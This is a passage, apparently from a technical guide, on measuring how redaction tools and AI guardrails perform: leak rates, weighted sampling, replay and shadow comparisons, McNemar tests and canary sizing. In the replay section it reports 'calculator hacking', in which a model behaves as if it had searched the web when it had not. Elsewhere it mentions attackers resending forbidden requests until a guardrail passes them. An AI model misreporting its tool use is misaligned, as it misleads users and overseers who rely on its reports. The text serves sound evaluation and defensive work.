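Redaction tools make many decisions in each text, so the unit of counting matters even more. A span is one stretch of text, such as a single appearance of a name. An entity is the person, number or address that the span refers to. If a letter contains a customer's name five times and the tool masks four of them, its span recall is 80%. But a reader can still learn the name, so the tool has failed to protect that entity, and the document counts as a leak.

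If a tool protects each entity with probability $r$ and its misses are independent, a document with $n$ entities leaks with probability

$$1 - r^n.$$

With 99% recall and ten entities, the chance of missing at least one is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$, or about one document in ten. To keep leaks to 1% of such documents, the tool would need about 99.9% recall.

Misses are seldom independent. One hundred misses across 1,000 documents could all fall on ten badly scanned pages, or one could fall in each of 100 documents. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 synthetic résumés with nine pieces of personal data each, and tested a tool that combined fixed patterns with the applicant's known name. It caught 800 of the 900 items, or 88.9%. If the misses had been independent, about 65% of the résumés would have leaked at least one item. All 100 leaked exactly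 one, the referee's name, because it was not known in advance and matched no pattern.

The three designs that added a language-processing model caught all 900 items. Even if 100 varied documents drawn at random produced no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3%. These résumés are weaker evidence than such a sample because they shared one layout and drew on only five referees' names. Yashwant and colleagues expect some misses on real text.

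Real documents can be much harder to redact. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports with race, skin colour and people's names removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a tool they had built for this purpose, on 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions. A report failed if even one item that should have been removed remained. A language model checked the redacted texts, and the researchers used a small set of human labels to correct for its errors. By this measure, bc2 failed on 3.3% of reports. Even when only names counted, two general-purpose tools, Presidio and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, failed on 71.3% and 66.6% of reports respectively.

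The 3.3% could be too high, because the checking model flagged many borderline cases. It could also be too low, because Walia and colleagues had improved bc2 by studying its errors on the same reports. Either way, a count of complaints would have been a poor substitute. Prosecutors' offices that used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in only 0.698% of the reports it processed. Prosecutors recorded that bc2 had missed race-related information in 678 of 17,933 cases in Contra Costa County, but in only 2 of 10,737 in San Luis Obispo County. The reports may differ between counties, but a 200-fold gap suggests that some offices record more of the failures than others.

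When a redaction tool is bad, almost every document leaks, so the document-level leak rate barely moves even if the tool gets better or worse. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested redaction on 500 images of business documents with 11,954 marked items. Models had to draw a box around each item, and a page counted as leaking if the model missed any critical item, meaning a direct identifier or a reference number that could lead to a person. When GPT-5.5 could run code to crop and enlarge the page, its F1 score for locating items, which combines recall with the share of its boxes that were right, rose from 0.090 to 0.249. The average share of critical items it missed on a page fell from 86% to 66%, but the share of leaking pages fell only from 99.0% to 96.8%. An operator whose tool leaks on almost every document should also track the number of missed items per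 document, or real progress and regressions will go unnoticed.

### Boundaries, labels and over-redaction

The LeakageBench figures depend heavily on what counts as a hit. A box counted only if its overlap with the true box was at least 75% of the area the two covered together, so a box twice as tall as the text would hide every letter and still count as a miss. Lowering the threshold to 50% reduced the share of pages on which GPT-5.5 with code leaked from 96.8% to 77.5%. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that box overlap does not directly measure how much text a mask covers. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that locating text in images is hard, but weaker evidence of how often a reader could still make out a name.

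Plain text has the same problem. On *REDACT* (2026), Vats, Agrawal and colleagues' benchmark of synthetic records in 25 languages, OpenAI's Privacy Filter had an F1 score of 0.512 when any overlap with a sensitive item of the same type counted as a hit, and 0.171 when the boundaries had to match exactly. Neither rule is suitable for a release gate, because an exact match penalises a tool for masking a stray comma, while any overlap gives full credit for a half-masked item, as in Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests. Yashwant and colleagues instead searched the redacted text for each whole original value, which would miss a phone number with half its digits showing. It is better to check whether the remaining characters would still disclose the item, and to state any exceptions in the policy, such as the last four digits of a bank card.

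Wrong labels matter less, since the mask hides the text either way. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues ignored labels, the share of leaking pages across all systems went from 96.8–100% to 94.5–100%, so few pages had counted as leaking only because of a wrong label. An operator can usually leave labels out of the leak count. Labels do matter if the product masks one type of data and blocks another, or if a model later has to work with the redacted text. For example, Yashwant and colleagues replace mentions of people with numbered placeholders so that a model can tell the applicant from the referee.

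Over-redaction is the opposite error, and recall does not detect it, because a tool that masked everything would have perfect recall. *Redacting Personal Data* measures over-redaction with a list of 600 job-related terms, such as employers and skills, that a tool should leave unmasked. All four designs kept every term, though the model-based designs would have masked "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment, without an added list of exceptions. An operator can easily copy this measure by listing terms that users need and counting how many the tool masks.

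Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, combine both errors in one number. They marked up 200 documents by hand and sorted sensitive items into mandatory ones, such as passwords, and contextual ones, which might or might not need masking. Leaving aside penalties for badly drawn masks on contextual items, their R-Score is roughly

$$\frac{\text{mandatory items masked}}{\text{mandatory items} + \text{false positives}},$$

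with partial credit for items that the tool masks in part. The best of 35 models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.71.

A combined score is helpful for ranking models but risky for a gate. Suppose a document has four mandatory items. Version 1 masks all four and two harmless words, and scores 4/6, or 0.67. Version 2 masks three of the four and nothing else, and scores 3/4, or 0.75. The score rises even though version 2 leaks an item that version 1 masked. As with refusals, giving each type of error its own margin is safer.

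The treatment of contextual items depends heavily on the policy. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact documents without seeing the official labels. On average, they masked 89.4% of mandatory items and left 94.1% of harmless text alone, but they masked only 47.7% of contextual items. Some masked nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any. Two careful reviewers could therefore report very different leak rates for the same output. The operator needs a written list of what must be redacted and what must be kept, and should leave everything else out of the gate until someone has decided how to classify it.

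A single leak rate for all kinds of data can also be misleading. Vats and colleagues graded items by sensitivity, with medical information and criminal records in the highest tier and details like a job title in the lowest. Presidio found 23% of the low-sensitivity items but only 7% of the high-sensitivity ones. The other four systems did best on the highest tier, so an operator cannot assume either pattern. The tiers are somewhat uncertain, because human annotators agreed on them little more than chance would predict, given how common each tier was. Setting a separate limit for each type of data, such as health details or account numbers, avoids the need to agree on tiers.

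### Estimating what got through

Over-refusals are fairly easy to find, because reviewers need only read a sample of the invented assistant's 4,000 daily refusals. Missed harms are among the 196,000 conversations that the guardrail let through. If about 0.3% of those are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will contain around six, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

The guardrail's own scores can help. A classifier that blocks at 0.50 has probably missed more harm among conversations scoring 0.45 than among those scoring 0.02. The operator can therefore sample high-scoring conversations more heavily, provided the log records each conversation's probability of selection. Each harmful conversation found then stands for $1/\pi$ conversations, where $\pi$ is that probability, and the estimated number of misses is

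$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\pi_i},$$

summed over the harmful conversations in the sample. Here is one invented day:

| Guardrail score | Let through | Reviewed | Weight ($1/\pi$) | Harmful in sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.50 | 4,000 | 500 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| 0.10–0.30 | 16,000 | 500 | 32 | 5 | 160 |
| Below 0.10 | 176,000 | 1,000 | 176 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 196,000 | 2,000 | | 55 | 560 |

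The reviewers found 55 harmful conversations instead of about six. Without the weights, an operator might report that 2.75% of passed conversations were harmful (55 of 2,000). The weighted estimate is 0.29% (560 of 196,000), about a tenth as high.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the bottom row. Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about 530 more misses a day. A single harmful conversation in that sample would have added 176 misses a day to the estimate. Skipping low-scoring conversations to save money would be a mistake, because they will include any new attack that the classifier misses completely, and weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of being selected.

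Walia and colleagues sampled short reports more heavily than long ones for human labeling. They selected each report of under 250 words with probability 0.0384 and each longer report with probability 0.00715, so each short report in the sample represented about 26 reports and each long one about 140. The sample contained 78 short reports and 25 long ones. This kept the reading manageable but reduced precision for long reports. The 3.3% leak rate concerns only long reports, so at most 25 of the human-checked reports could bear on it directly.

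The review process at Uber also needs weights. Suppose the judge disagrees with the guardrail on 200 of 10,000 conversations, and people review all 200 along with 490 of the other 9,800. Each error found among the 490 counts 20 times, because people reviewed one in 20 of the conversations where the judge and guardrail agree. If they find 90 errors among the 200 and two among the 490, the weighted estimate is 130 errors, compared with a raw count of 92.

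A model's trained refusals usually have no score, so the operator can use a separate classifier's score or sample more heavily from subjects where harm is more likely, such as security. For redaction, it makes sense to oversample texts that still contain long numbers or capitalised names after masking. Oversampling the wrong texts makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every text has a known chance of selection.

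## Comparing two versions on the same inputs

When two versions of a guardrail run on the same conversations, most of their decisions match, so reviewers can concentrate on the few that differ. Using the same conversations also makes it easier to tell a real change from chance. An operator can run both versions on stored conversations (replay) or on live ones (shadow deployment).

### Replaying stored conversations

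How to replay depends on what the update changes. If it replaces only a classifier, the operator runs the old and new classifiers on a random sample of stored conversations, including the main model's responses. If it changes the refusals that the main model writes, both versions of that model have to write a new response to each stored request.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second kind at OpenAI. The team picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model writes the next response, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the team grades live traffic in the same way to see how accurate the forecast was.

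Replaying only the last message of each conversation would take less compute, but it wouldn't test how the model responds in the full conversation. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), removing the earlier turns and keeping the final message unchanged materially changed 44.7% of answers.

Apart from the change under test, both versions should use the same main model, system prompt, retrieved passages, temperature and blocking threshold. Suppose an operator retrains a classifier and an engineer also lowers its threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. If refusals rise in the replay, nobody can tell whether the retraining caused the increase. An operator who plans to release both changes should still test them together, because users will get both, and then test each one separately if the result is bad.

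The operator should also rerun version 1 instead of reusing its logged decisions, because the replay software may behave differently from the live service. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the results with its live behavior. Because the model was the same, any gap came mainly from the replay setup, and such gaps explained most of their largest forecasting errors. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. If an operator compared a replay of version 2 with version 1's live record, an error like this would look like an effect of the update.

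The forecasts were still useful. When the live rate of a category of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay did no better than assuming no change from the previous model, but many of those rates had barely changed. Large changes matter more for a gate, and replay was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that had them.

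Agents are harder to replay because a tool's result depends on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a file. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this imitator access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results, and read-only network services. A model asked to pick out the real session then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the rate that guessing would produce. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

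### Which conversations an operator can use

Privacy rules limit what can go into the sample. For their main tests, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. Such a replay could therefore show no new refusals even if a guardrail had started blocking contracts uploaded by law firms.

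The team also automatically removed identifying details from every conversation before using it. This probably has little effect on most refusals, but it makes the conversations almost useless for testing a redaction tool, because the names and numbers the tool should mask are already gone. An operator could fill the gaps with invented details in the same format, although these might lack the odd spellings and layouts that cause many real leaks.

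Operators without stored traffic can use public conversations such as WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. Even an operator's own traffic goes out of date. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that.

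### Running the new version in shadow

In a shadow deployment, version 2 evaluates the same live text as version 1 at about the same time, and the operator logs both decisions with the version numbers. Both versions get the same history and retrieved passages, so the operator has less to reconstruct than in a replay.

Shadow running can also cover traffic whose text the operator is not allowed to keep, because a log of decisions doesn't have to contain any text. The routine metrics that Pal and colleagues describe at Uber hold identifiers and totals instead of messages. For debugging, the team keeps a sample of the text, redacted or cut to the minimum, and deletes it after a set period. Once the text is gone, however, reviewers cannot read the messages on which the two versions disagreed.

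Some of version 2's decisions remain unknown because its output check has no response to read when version 1 blocks a request before the main model answers. As in a replay, a conversation stops being realistic for version 2 after the two versions first disagree, so it is best to count only the first disagreement in each conversation. If the update changes the main model, the operator also has to pay for a second, hidden response and keep the new model from using real tools, since a customer might otherwise be charged twice.

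Live traffic reveals faults that earlier tests miss, including some unrelated to timing. In the *Governed Capability Evolution* experiments, an average round of shadow running caught 17 cases of drift from policy that the sandbox had missed, as well as 8 cases of unstable retries.

Version 2 has to stay the same throughout the shadow period, or some of the logged disagreements will come from a version that no longer exists. Uber's team freezes a copy of the policy and uses it for both shadow running and the limited release that follows. Anyone who wants to change the policy has to edit a new copy, which goes through the tests from the beginning.

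The people who read the shadow results have often built the new version, so they may be inclined to approve it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that wrote down its conditions for switching on a monitor before looking at the shadow data. No recurring pattern of false alarms could remain unfixed, the running cost had to be sustainable, and the monitor needed at least one confirmed catch unless it had raised no alarms. The team had previously seen useful defences stay in shadow mode indefinitely because people were too cautious, so it leaned towards switching the monitor on, which a single setting could reverse. These conditions are reasonable for a monitor that alerts staff, but they are too loose for a guardrail that refuses users, where the operator needs a numerical limit on new errors.

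*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal normally runs new controls in shadow mode first. Its gateway connects more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications to AI models, and handles about 200 billion tokens a day. When an administrator adds a spending limit, the gateway first calculates whom the limit would block and shows people how close they are to it, but blocks nobody. One reason is that the gateway rejects requests when it cannot evaluate a limit that is in force, so a faulty new rule could cut off AI tools for the whole company, whereas in shadow mode the gateway only logs the error.

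A spending rule always gives the same answer for the same input, so two versions are easy to compare. When PayPal replaced the software that evaluates its rules, the team ran the old and new software side by side and tested that their decisions were identical. Any difference would have meant a bug. A guardrail built on a model gives different answers on some inputs when run twice (55 in 10,000 in the invented A/A test), so its operator needs a way to decide when differences between versions are more than noise.

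### A test that uses only the disagreements

Suppose the operator replays 10,000 conversations through both versions of the invented assistant's guardrail:

| | Version 2 refuses | Version 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1 refuses** | 150 | 50 |
| **Version 1 answers** | 90 | 9,710 |

Version 1 refuses 200 conversations and version 2 refuses 240. The 150 conversations that both refuse cancel out when the totals are subtracted, so the difference of 40 is the 90 that only version 2 refuses minus the 50 that only version 1 refuses.

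The same cancellation works for probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{only 1 refuses}] = \Pr[\text{1 refuses}] - \Pr[\text{both refuse}]$$

$$\Pr[\text{only 2 refuses}] = \Pr[\text{2 refuses}] - \Pr[\text{both refuse}]$$

If the two versions have the same underlying refusal rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, because the inputs that both versions refuse contribute equally to both rates. This holds whether the disagreements come from random flips or from an update that changed many decisions but left the overall rate the same.

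Let $n_1$ be the number of conversations that only version 1 refuses, $n_2$ the number that only version 2 refuses, and $n = n_1 + n_2$. The chance that $n$ fair tosses produce at least $n_2$ heads is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=n_2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the p-value of the exact one-sided McNemar test, whose original version Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation, and one-sided because it counts only splits towards more refusals. With eight disagreements, seven of them new refusals, 9 of the 256 possible sequences of tosses are at least that lopsided towards refusals, so $p$ is 3.5%.

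For the 90–50 split, $p$ is about 0.0005. With this many disagreements, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

$$z = \frac{n_2 - n_1}{\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{140}} \approx 3.4.$$

If the operator ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 10,000, the difference would be only about 1.9 standard errors, with a one-sided $p$ of about 0.027. That calculation allows for one sample happening to contain more risky conversations than the other, which cannot happen here because both versions receive the same conversations. Separate samples would have to be about three times as large to give the same precision.

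The 95% interval for the increase in the refusal rate runs from 0.17 to 0.63 percentage points, or about 340 to 1,260 more refusals a day on the full traffic. Version 2 almost certainly refuses more often. If the operator's margin is 0.5 points, the increase could be within the margin or above it, so holding the release is sensible.

### Labelling the disagreements

The same cancellation reduces the work of labelling. When both versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the conversation does not affect the difference in their error rates. Reviewers therefore need to read only the 140 disagreements. Suppose they find this:

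| | Policy permits | Policy forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only version 1 refuses** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Only version 2 refuses** | 70 | 20 | 90 |

Version 2 adds 70 over-refusals and removes 35, which gives a $z$ of about 3.4. It also misses 15 harmful conversations that version 1 caught, but catches 20 that version 1 missed, a difference that chance could easily produce. The extra refusals are therefore mostly mistakes, with no clear gain in safety. The 140 labels do not reveal errors that both versions make.

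For redaction, a program can find the texts in which the two versions mask different characters, and reviewers can check those for leaks. But leaks are so rare that there are often only a few texts on which one version leaks and the other doesn't. Suppose version 2 leaks on the same ten texts as version 1 and on four others. If each version were equally likely to be the one that leaks when they disagree, version 2 would be the one in all four cases with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so the test doesn't flag a regression at the 5% level. It needs at least five disagreements to do so.

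The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If one customer's script sends the same request 30 times and version 2 refuses it every time, the count rises by 30, but the evidence is closer to that of a single conversation. Limiting the number of conversations from each user helps. Uber's team sets similar limits on each source when it builds test sets from production traffic.

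### How random flips hide a change

Because random flips split about evenly between the two directions, they make a real change harder to detect. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, derive the effect on power. If version 2 raises the refusal rate by $\delta$ and the versions disagree on a share $f$ of $N$ conversations, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a power of roughly

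$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \delta\sqrt{N/f}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For a true increase of 0.3 percentage points and 10,000 conversations, this gives:

| Random flips | Total disagreements | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 85 | 95% |
| 110 | 140 | 81% |
| 270 | 300 | 53% |
| 570 | 600 | 34% |

The first row uses the number of flips from the invented A/A test. The update in the last row is just as harmful, but the gate would miss it about two times in three. Power depends only on the ratio of $N$ to $f$, so an operator whose versions disagree twice as often needs twice as many conversations for the same power. Running each version several times and comparing the majority decisions reduces the random flips, but it multiplies the compute needed for the replay and measures something slightly different from the single run that a user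 gets.

### What tests of accuracy show

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used McNemar's test to check whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. They compared 17 variants of four models with the originals on up to 25,282 benchmark questions. Four of the variants should have been as accurate as the originals, since they were the same model rerun or moved to different software or hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of their answers still flipped between right and wrong, but the test flagged none of the four.

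Two other variants show why the direction of the flips matters more than their number. Both are quantized versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which means they store some of its numbers with fewer digits. In one, 8.7% of answers flipped and accuracy did not fall. In the other, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. A rule based only on the flip rate would have treated them almost identically.

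The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues report as significant is 0.3 points, on a 70-billion-parameter model. About 850 of 20,282 answers flipped, and just under 60 more became wrong than became right. The evidence is weaker than for the 0.79-point drop, because the p-value is 0.025 and, with 17 comparisons, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about a third of the time even if no variant were worse. But the same kind of quantization clearly harmed the smaller model, which makes a real drop more plausible.

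The same mathematics applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including refusals. A benchmark comes with correct answers, so a fall in accuracy is always bad, but someone has to label the disagreements to tell whether a rise in refusals is good or bad. A 0.3-point change is small for a model that gets about half its answers right, but it is a 15% increase for a guardrail that refuses 2% of conversations. Refusals on ordinary traffic probably change between versions less often than benchmark answers do. If the versions disagree on 0.85% of inputs instead of 4.2%, the operator needs about a fifth as many inputs to detect a change of the same size.

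Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping test items that are unlikely to flip, since they cost money and add almost no evidence. They ran the original 8-billion-parameter model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the set by more than 40% but kept 86% of the flips caused by one quantized variant and 89% of those caused by another.

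This advice is risky for a guardrail. Questions that flip at random are near the old model's boundary, but an update can also create errors far from it. If version 2 starts refusing recipes that mention knives, version 1 will have answered the affected conversations every time, so a trimmed set would contain hardly any of them. A safer way to save money is to keep a random share of the stable conversations and give each one more weight. The operator should choose the set from separate runs and then rerun both versions on it, because reusing the selection runs would bias the comparison.

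### A month of shadow running at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues describe a new two-stage safeguard that Anthropic ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and uses very little compute. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. The decision to block depends on both scores. Over the month, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

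Developers have to set a classifier's threshold before they have live results. For their earlier designs, Cunningham and colleagues set it on WildChat, usually at the level that would refuse 0.1% of the chats. (In a two-stage design without the probe, they set only the second stage this way.) In production, these designs refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. The public data therefore gave the right order of magnitude, but the live rate was up to 64% lower.

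Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two samples are not comparable enough to support that figure. The 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* is the increase in refusals on a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries flagged during a month of traffic. The main model had also changed. The first system's classifiers were designed to block information about chemical weapons, and the new system also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

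Cunningham and colleagues provide a closer comparison with their own version of the earlier design, which used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs and refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system's refusal rate is about a third lower, but slightly higher than the 0.038% and 0.036% of two intermediate designs. Even these figures come from different periods and partly from different main models. If Anthropic had run the old and new classifiers on the same month of traffic, it could have compared them query by query.

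The announcement also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. That figure includes any correct refusals, so over-refusals by this safeguard make up at most 0.05% of queries.

### How users respond to a refusal

Users never see version 2's refusals in either replay or shadow running. Each of the 90 new refusals in the invented replay therefore counts the same, whether the user would have rephrased and got an answer within seconds or switched to a competitor.

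Retries can also push the number of refused requests above the forecast from the replay. A clearer refusal message might reduce retries without changing any of the guardrail's decisions.

An operator could ask a language model to play the user and continue the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts of how often a model misbehaves. A simulated user is probably an even poorer guide to whether a real customer would cancel a subscription. To find that out, the operator has to show the new refusals to some real users.

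## Sizing a live canary

A canary has to be small enough to limit the harm from a bad update but large enough to show that the update is bad. The right size depends mainly on how common the measured outcome already is and how large a regression the operator needs to detect.

### Assigning users to the two arms

Teams commonly pick the canary's users by running each user's ID and a label for the release through a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but stays the same for that user and release. If the numbers run from 0 to 9,999, users with numbers below 100 could get version 2 and those from 100 to 199 could form the control arm, giving each arm about 1% of users. A new label for the next release reshuffles everyone, so the same people don't test every update.

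Assigning each request separately would let the arms interfere with each other. In Google's example, a client's first request goes to the canary and its second goes to the control. The canary's response may change what the client sends next, which changes how the control behaves. This would happen often with a guardrail, because people rephrase after a refusal. The control would receive questions that users had reworded because of the canary, and its refusal rate would shift. An attacker could also resend a forbidden request until it reached whichever version let it through.

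The operator can check the assignment by counting users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules for judging experiments, which include a test of whether the arms have the expected sizes. If two arms that should be equal end up with 4,000 and 3,700 users, something is probably wrong, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 experiments. For example, version 2 may crash on long prompts, leaving the users who sent them missing from the log. Counting conversations would be a worse check because a guardrail that annoys users may well lead them to start fewer.

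Comparing the canary with last week's refusal rate instead of a control arm can easily mislead. In the invented A/A test, version 1 refused 10% of security questions and about 1.5% of everything else. Suppose news of a data breach doubles security questions from 6% to 12% of traffic. Version 1's refusal rate then rises from 2.0% to 2.5% without any update. An operator who compared the canary with last week would blame version 2, but a control arm would show the same rise. A drop in security questions could also hide a real regression.

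Even with a control arm, a metric can mislead if it covers time before the canary started. Google describes a 30-minute canary that engineers judge by errors per hour. If an unrelated fault causes errors shortly before the canary starts, the hourly figure still includes them. A seven-day average of refusals would have the same problem in a three-day canary. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results.

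### Google's canary analysis service

Google's article *Canary Analysis* (2018) describes a shared service that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to the company's systems every day. A release tool applies a change to part of a system, then specifies the canary processes, the control processes and the period to compare. The service fetches measurements such as crash rates for both groups and runs a statistical test on each pair. If any test fails, the evaluation fails. The release tool normally receives only a pass or a fail, without a p-value, because Google wanted to keep the decision rule in one place.

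The service needs at least five minutes of data, which is often enough to show that a busy server has started crashing. For the invented assistant, a canary with 1% of traffic would handle only about seven conversations in that time, and most five-minute periods would contain no refusals.

The service keeps a record of how each test came out in similar past releases and disregards failures that are typical for the system being released, so engineers don't have to choose thresholds. A known risk is that repeatedly retrying a bad release eventually makes its failures count as typical. A margin fixed in advance is safer for a guardrail, because refusals could otherwise rise gradually over many releases without ever looking unusual.

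The tests also measure relative change, which by the article's own account works very badly when the normal value is close to zero. If the canary has one leak and the control has none, the relative increase is infinite, but that leak could easily be due to chance.

According to the article, the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and teams without it write noticeably more postmortems (formal reviews of failures). The postmortem comparison is weak evidence because teams that adopted the service may already have been more careful. The service's developers considered ignoring a random subset of failed evaluations to measure the resulting damage, but they expected outages to vary too much in size for a clear answer.

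### The sample size formula

Let $p_1$ be version 1's rate of some outcome and $p_2$ the higher rate that the operator wants to detect. With arms of equal size, the number of conversations needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. If the true difference were exactly 1.645 standard errors, half of all samples would show a smaller difference, and the test would miss the regression half the time. Adding $z_\beta$ puts the true difference further above the threshold. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842, so $(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$ is about 6.18.

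To detect a rise in refusals from 2.0% to 2.5%, the operator needs

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.0196 + 0.0244)}{0.005^2} \approx 10{,}900$$

conversations in each arm. Because the difference is squared, detecting half the rise takes almost four times as many. Very large regressions need hardly any. An early prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an operator would notice that within 50 conversations.

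For rare outcomes, the sample must be large enough to contain a reasonable number of events. Detecting a doubling from a control rate of $p_1$ requires about $18.5/p_1$ labelled conversations per arm, enough for roughly 19 events in the control arm and 37 in the canary. Detecting a rise in leaks from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore requires about 18,500 labelled conversations per arm.

Some guardrails trigger even less often. Cunningham and colleagues compared several designs, and the production refusal rate was 0.050% for the newest and 0.073% for the oldest. A canary would need about 144,000 queries per arm to detect a rise from 0.050% to 0.073%.

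The invented assistant handles 200,000 conversations a day, so each 1% of traffic provides 2,000. If every query counts as one conversation, the canary would take this long:

| Outcome | Rise to detect | Conversations per arm | Days with 1% in each arm | Days with 5% in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2.0% to 2.5% | 10,900 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Refusals | 2.0% to 2.25% | 41,100 | 21 | 4.1 |
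| Leaks | 0.1% to 0.2% | 18,500 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Rare blocks | 0.050% to 0.073% | 144,000 | 72 | 14 |

It makes sense to run the canary for a full week, even if a day would provide enough conversations, because version 2 might handle weekday traffic well but weekend traffic badly. With 1% of traffic in each arm, a week provides 14,000 conversations per arm, enough to detect a rise in refusals to 2.5%. The operator should fix the length in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates this calculation. The next section covers methods that allow repeated checks.

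A larger control arm can shorten the canary. The log counts refusals automatically, so if 5% of users get version 2, the other 95% can all serve as controls. The canary then needs about 6,300 conversations to detect a rise to 2.5%, instead of 10,900. Adding more controls would barely help, because most of the remaining noise comes from the canary.

### Reviewer hours

With 10,900 conversations per arm and refusal rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, reviewers would have about 490 refusals to check against the policy, which would take about eight hours at one minute each.

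Detecting a rise in leaks takes far longer, because reviewers have to read every sampled text. Two arms of 18,500 texts make 37,000, which would take about 617 hours to read at a minute each. That is about 15 weeks of work for one full-time reviewer. If version 2 had doubled the leak rate, about 19 extra texts would leak in the canary before the test could detect the increase.

It is therefore better to look for leaks in a replay before the canary, because a replay requires reviewers to read only the texts that the two versions mask differently. The operator can make the same comparison during the canary by running version 1 in shadow on the canary's texts.

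### "No significant rise" and "within the margin"

A test that finds no significant rise may simply have too little data. If version 2's true refusal rate is 2.5% and the operator collects only 500 conversations per arm, the test will find a significant rise only about 13% of the time. A gate that passes version 2 whenever the test finds no significant rise would therefore pass it about 87% of the time, and collecting less data makes a regression more likely to pass.

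Reversing the null hypothesis removes that reward. In this non-inferiority test, version 2 passes a margin of $M$ only if

$$\hat{p}_2 - \hat{p}_1 + 1.645 \times SE < M,$$

where $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_2$ are the observed rates. The left side is the largest rise that fits the data reasonably well. With 500 conversations per arm and no true change, version 2 would pass a margin of 0.5 points only about 14% of the time, so the operator has to collect more data to have a good chance of releasing it.

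If the two versions really have the same rate $p$, the number of conversations needed per arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{M^2}.$$

For a 2.0% refusal rate and a margin of 0.5 points, this comes to about 9,700. Suppose the operator runs a canary of that size and the control arm has 194 refusals. The two tests then give these results:

| Refusals in the canary | Significant rise? | Shown to be within the margin? |
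|---|---|---|
| 209 or fewer | No | Yes |
| 210 to 227 | No | No |
| 228 or more | Yes | No |

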